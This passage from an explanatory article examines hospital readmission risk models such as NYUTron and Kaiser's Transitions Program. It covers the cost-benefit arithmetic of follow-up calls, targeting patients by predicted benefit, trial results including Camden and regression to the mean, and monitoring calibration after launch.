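The hospital should follow up 400 patients with the more effective program, but only 100 with the less effective one. If it uses the more effective program but has staff for only 100 patients, the table shows that paying to follow up the other 300 would save a further $76,800.

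Bulgakov and Turchin (2026), in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, give a related formula for the share of event costs that a program saves:

saving = recall × (effectiveness − k / precision)

Recall is the share of readmissions found, and k is the cost of follow-up divided by the cost of a readmission. With NYUTron's live results and the invented costs above, a program would save 8.5% of readmission costs if it prevented 20% of the readmissions it targets, but would lose money if it prevented 8%.

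By the same arithmetic, each additional readmission found without more false alerts is worth $2,880 with the more effective program. In the Japanese study, gradient boosting found about two more readmissions per 1,000 discharges than LASSO regression, which would be worth $5,760. If the hospital instead kept the regression and raised the program's effectiveness from 20% to 25%, it would save about $39,000. A gain of 0.07 in AUROC would be worth about $43,000, but the fair comparisons don't support a gain that large.

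### High risk and high benefit

These calculations assume that follow-up prevents the same share of readmissions at every level of risk, which may be badly wrong. Marafino and colleagues compare two patients. Follow-up would lower the first patient's risk from 60% to 50% and the second's from 30% to 10%. A hospital with one follow-up place left should give it to the second patient, but a risk score ranks the first higher.

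The sickest patients may gain little from a phone call because it can't repair a failing heart, and many of them already see several specialists. A patient with a new diagnosis or an unfamiliar drug may be at lower risk overall but have a problem that a nurse can solve. Ranking patients by risk works better in some other areas of medicine. For example, patients with liver failure who are most likely to die within three months also gain the most from a transplant.

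A model can correctly predict a readmission that the hospital could not have prevented. Doctors reviewed 100 readmissions that NYUTron had predicted in live use and judged 27 of them preventable at the time of discharge. Another 39 were planned, and NYUTron had given the planned readmissions an average risk of 82%, compared with 32% for the unplanned ones. A list sorted by score would therefore have had many patients with planned readmissions at the top. If the sample is typical, staff would have had to review about 18 alerts to find one preventable readmission.

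Focusing on patients with high scores also misses most readmissions. At Kaiser, patients below the 25% risk threshold accounted for 63% of readmissions because they made up 83% of stays.

### Predicting the effect of follow-up

Marafino and colleagues tried to predict the benefit directly. For a patient with characteristics x, they estimated

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

where Y(1) is the outcome with the program and Y(0) the outcome without it, each equal to 1 for a readmission and 0 otherwise. A τ of −0.05 means that the program lowers the risk by 5 percentage points. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one patient, so the researchers compared similar patients from before and after the program began.

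Their method was a causal forest of 8,000 decision trees. Each tree splits patients into groups by how much the program helps them, rather than by how likely they are to return, as an ordinary tree would. The estimated effect in each final group is the readmission rate of treated patients minus that of untreated ones. The groups and the rates come from separate parts of the data, so that a chance difference doesn't both create a group and count as evidence of an effect there.

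The estimated benefit was largest for patients with a risk of about 15% to 35% and shrank toward zero at higher risks. For some patients who were very ill at discharge, the program appeared to raise the chance of readmission. The case managers told patients which symptoms to return for, so some of these readmissions may have been necessary, and the increase may not mean the program did harm.

The researchers then estimated what different ways of choosing patients would have achieved in 2018. The benefit-based options choose the patients with the largest predicted effects within each five-point band of risk.

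| Patients chosen | Follow-ups | Readmissions prevented | Follow-ups per readmission prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of 25% or more | 39,985 | 1,246 | 33 |
| Top 10% by benefit | 18,993 | 1,461 | 13 |
| Top 20% by benefit | 39,648 | 2,478 | 16 |
| Top 50% by benefit | 102,534 | 4,458 | 23 |

Choosing patients by estimated benefit would have prevented twice as many readmissions with almost the same number of follow-ups. But much of this projected gain depends on extrapolation, because the program had never enrolled patients with a risk below 25%. The forest estimated the program's effect on them from higher-risk patients who were similar in age, illnesses and other characteristics.

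Kaiser tested part of this approach in a randomized trial between May and December 2022 (Marafino, Plimier and colleagues, 2025). The researchers replaced the causal forest with two logistic regressions, one predicting readmission with the program and the other without it, and used the difference between the two predictions as the expected benefit. They randomly assigned 9,959 patients with low risk but high expected benefit to the program or to usual care. In the program group 7.7% were readmitted, compared with 8.2% in the usual-care group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

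If the difference is real, staff have to follow up about 200 such patients to prevent one readmission, far more than the projected 16. The projection also covered patients at higher risk, and many patients assigned to the program never took part because they declined or a case manager closed the referral. Even so, the trial rules out the average benefit of 6 percentage points implied by the figure of 16, which would have cut readmissions in this group by about three-quarters. The trial didn't test whether choosing patients by benefit is better than choosing them by risk, because both groups contained patients chosen by benefit.

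Readmissions among eligible patients fell from 97% of the expected number before the trial to 79% during it. Most of the fall probably had a cause other than the program, because the usual-care group did almost as well as the program group. The period before the trial also included the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic. Kaiser's researchers still count the fall in the program's favor.

The best evidence for choosing patients by predicted benefit comes from Medicaid, the American insurance program for people with low incomes. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, a 2026 study, followed patients prioritized by care teams using one method or the other. Ranking by predicted benefit led to fewer acute care visits, although the teams reached and engaged similar shares of both groups. This method tended to select people with new diagnoses, insurance denials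 or new social needs. The study wasn't a randomized trial, and it counted acute visits rather than readmissions.

### Programs that used a score

The largest evaluation is of the original Transitions Program. *Evaluation of an intervention targeted with predictive analytics to prevent readmissions* (Marafino, Escobar and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 1.5 million admissions from 2010 to 2018. It compared the change in readmissions among patients above the risk threshold with the change among those below it. The program was associated with a drop of 2.5 percentage points in readmissions and no change in deaths.

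The researchers also compared patients whose predicted risk was just above or just below the 25% threshold. A patient at 26% is hardly sicker than one at 24%, but only the first got the calls, so a sudden difference at the threshold is likely to come from the program. Readmissions dropped by 2.7 percentage points at the threshold, and deaths may have fallen slightly too. Kaiser Permanente's *Calling patients after a hospital stay gets results* reports that case managers reached only 35.7% of patients, so a better way of contacting people might prevent more readmissions than a better score.

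A smaller pilot came closer to testing an explainable model. From November 2018, Mayo Clinic's hospital in La Crosse, Wisconsin, used a commercial model based on decision trees. Each morning it listed every high-risk patient's risk factors and suggested actions, such as a referral to a dietitian. Staff marked these patients on the ward's whiteboard and discussed them at a daily meeting. Over six months, 8.1% of patients were readmitted, compared with 11.4% in the same months a year earlier. The rate at three similar hospitals fell from 9.3% to 8.8%, so the pilot hospital's rate fell by 2.8 percentage points more.

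La Crosse started with a higher readmission rate than the other hospitals, and some of its improvement may have been a return to normal after a bad year. The subgroup results are also hard to reconcile with the total. During the pilot, 34% of high-risk patients and 6.1% of low-risk patients were readmitted. Since the model classed about a quarter of patients as high-risk, the overall rate should have been about 13%, not 8.1%, unless the figures cover different sets of patients.

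Staff at La Crosse often found the suggested actions unsuitable, or the same for very different patients. The project team thought the model helped mostly by identifying patients for staff to discuss. This is weak evidence that staff don't need reasons for a risk score, because no group of staff saw the scores alone.

Two studies of heart failure show how much depends on the follow-up patients receive. *Allocating Scarce Resources in Real Time to Reduce Heart Failure Readmissions* (Amarasingham, Patel and colleagues, 2013) found that readmissions fell after a hospital directed its existing resources to higher-risk patients. Rates for pneumonia and heart attack, which the program didn't cover, did not change significantly, so a general improvement at the hospital is a less likely explanation. *Evaluation of a Transitional Care Program After Hospitalization for Heart Failure* (Baecker, Meyers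 and colleagues, 2020) studied 26,128 patients at Kaiser's hospitals in Southern California. Neither an early home visit nor a call from a case manager was associated with fewer readmissions, and a clinic visit within seven days had only a marginal association.

### Camden and regression to the mean

*Health Care Hotspotting* (Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) tested a well-known program in Camden, New Jersey, for people with complex medical and social problems who were often in the hospital. The trial randomly assigned 800 of them to the program or to usual care. Within 180 days, 62.3% of the program group and 61.7% of the usual-care group were readmitted.

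Admissions in the program group fell by 38 percentage points between the six months before enrollment and the six months after, but the usual-care group improved by about as much. Looking only at the program group would therefore have made the program seem effective. This pattern is called regression to the mean. People selected at an unusually bad time tend to do better afterward, whatever care they receive.

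Admission rates can fall sharply after enrollment even if a program does nothing. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 20% chance of a hospital stay in any six months. About 200 have a stay in the first six months, and a program then enrolls all of them. In the next six months, about 40 of the 200 have another stay, so the group's admission rate has dropped from 100% to 20%. Readmission models rely heavily on past admissions, so any group with high scores will contain many people who have just had more admissions than is usual for them.

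Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023) reanalyzed the trial in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* and found fewer readmissions among patients who participated more in the program. They think the main analysis missed a real effect because it counted everyone assigned to the program, including those who hardly took part. But patients who answer calls and keep appointments may have been more likely to stay well anyway, so the randomized comparison in the main analysis is stronger evidence.

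*Transitional care for the highest risk patients* reports on a trial in Singapore of 840 patients who had two or more recent unscheduled readmissions and a total of at least 10 on LACE, a readable risk score. An early clinic visit and follow-up by a multidisciplinary team didn't significantly reduce readmissions, though the patients were more satisfied.

| Program | How it chose patients | Comparison | Result |
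|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser, from 2016 | Conventional risk model | Patients below the threshold | 2.5 points fewer readmissions |
| La Crosse, from 2018 | Tree-based risk model with reasons | Three other hospitals | 2.8 points fewer |
| Camden | Past admissions and complex needs | Randomized | No significant difference |
| Singapore | LACE and past readmissions | Randomized | No significant difference |
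| Kaiser, 2022 | Predicted benefit, at low risk | Randomized | No significant difference |

Both favorable results come from studies without random assignment, which suggests at least part of the apparent benefit is an artifact. But the three trials enrolled people at either very high or fairly low risk, so Kaiser's calls may still help patients in between, as its comparison around the 25% threshold suggests.

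The results of these five programs can't be attributed to deep networks or to explanations. None of the programs used a deep network. The live test of NYUTron, which is a deep network, didn't change anyone's care, and Jiang and colleagues say its ultimate validation must come from randomized trials. The La Crosse pilot displayed reasons for its risk scores, but its design can't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the scores, the daily meetings or the follow-up.

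A trial could compare a network with a regression by randomly assigning which model is used to select each patient for follow-up, with the same follow-up in both groups. If the network identifies 15 more readmissions per 1,000 discharges than the regression, and follow-up prevents a fifth of them, the readmission rates would differ by 0.3 percentage points. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 185,000 patients per group. Studying only patients on whom the two models disagree would reduce the number considerably. For most hospitals, it is more practical to test whether the follow-up works in a trial and to use net benefit to choose between models.

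### Monitoring after launch

A hospital should track how many alerts the model produces, how many flagged patients staff reach, and how often staff override the model's selections. It should report deaths alongside readmissions, because a program can lower readmissions by discouraging patients from returning when they need to. Medicare's incentives don't guard against this well. In fiscal year 2016, the maximum penalty for excess readmissions was 3% of certain hospital payments, while the maximum for excess deaths was 0.2%.

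NYUTron's accuracy varied over time and between groups of patients, so an overall AUROC isn't enough to judge it by. Its AUROC fell from 0.84 on notes from its training years to 0.80 on later ones. By department, it was highest in neurology, at 0.90, and only 0.68 in internal medicine, where it was 0.64 for cancer patients. Accuracy declined with age after 40 and was lowest for patients in their eighties, who formed the largest age group. It was also somewhat lower for Black patients than for the other large racial groups. July was one of the worst months, possibly because new doctors start then and write notes differently.

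Each of these groups needs its own calibration check, repeated after any major change to the records, because a 25% threshold is fair only if 25% means the same risk for everyone. If the model underestimates older patients' risk, some will not get calls that younger patients with the same true risk receive.

A successful program makes calibration harder to judge. Suppose 27% of a group of patients would be readmitted without follow-up calls, and the calls lower this to 24.5%, about the effect Kaiser found. A model that predicts 27% will then seem to overestimate their risk. If engineers retrain it on the new records, it will learn to give these patients a risk of 24.5%, which is below the 25% threshold. Their calls will stop, and their readmission rate will return to 27%. As with asthma in the pneumonia data, the low risk estimate will reflect the effect of the care patients received.

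Training only on records from before the program keeps the effect of follow-up calls out of the data, but those records become outdated. Kaiser built its original score on discharges from 2010 to 2013 and was still using it to select patients in 2018. A hospital can instead record who received calls and train the model to predict each patient's risk without them. This requires data on some recent patients above the risk threshold who weren't called. When staff can't call everyone, the hospital can fill the last places on the call list by lottery. The readmission rate among patients who weren't drawn shows the risk without calls, and comparing it with the rate among those who were drawn shows whether the calls still work.
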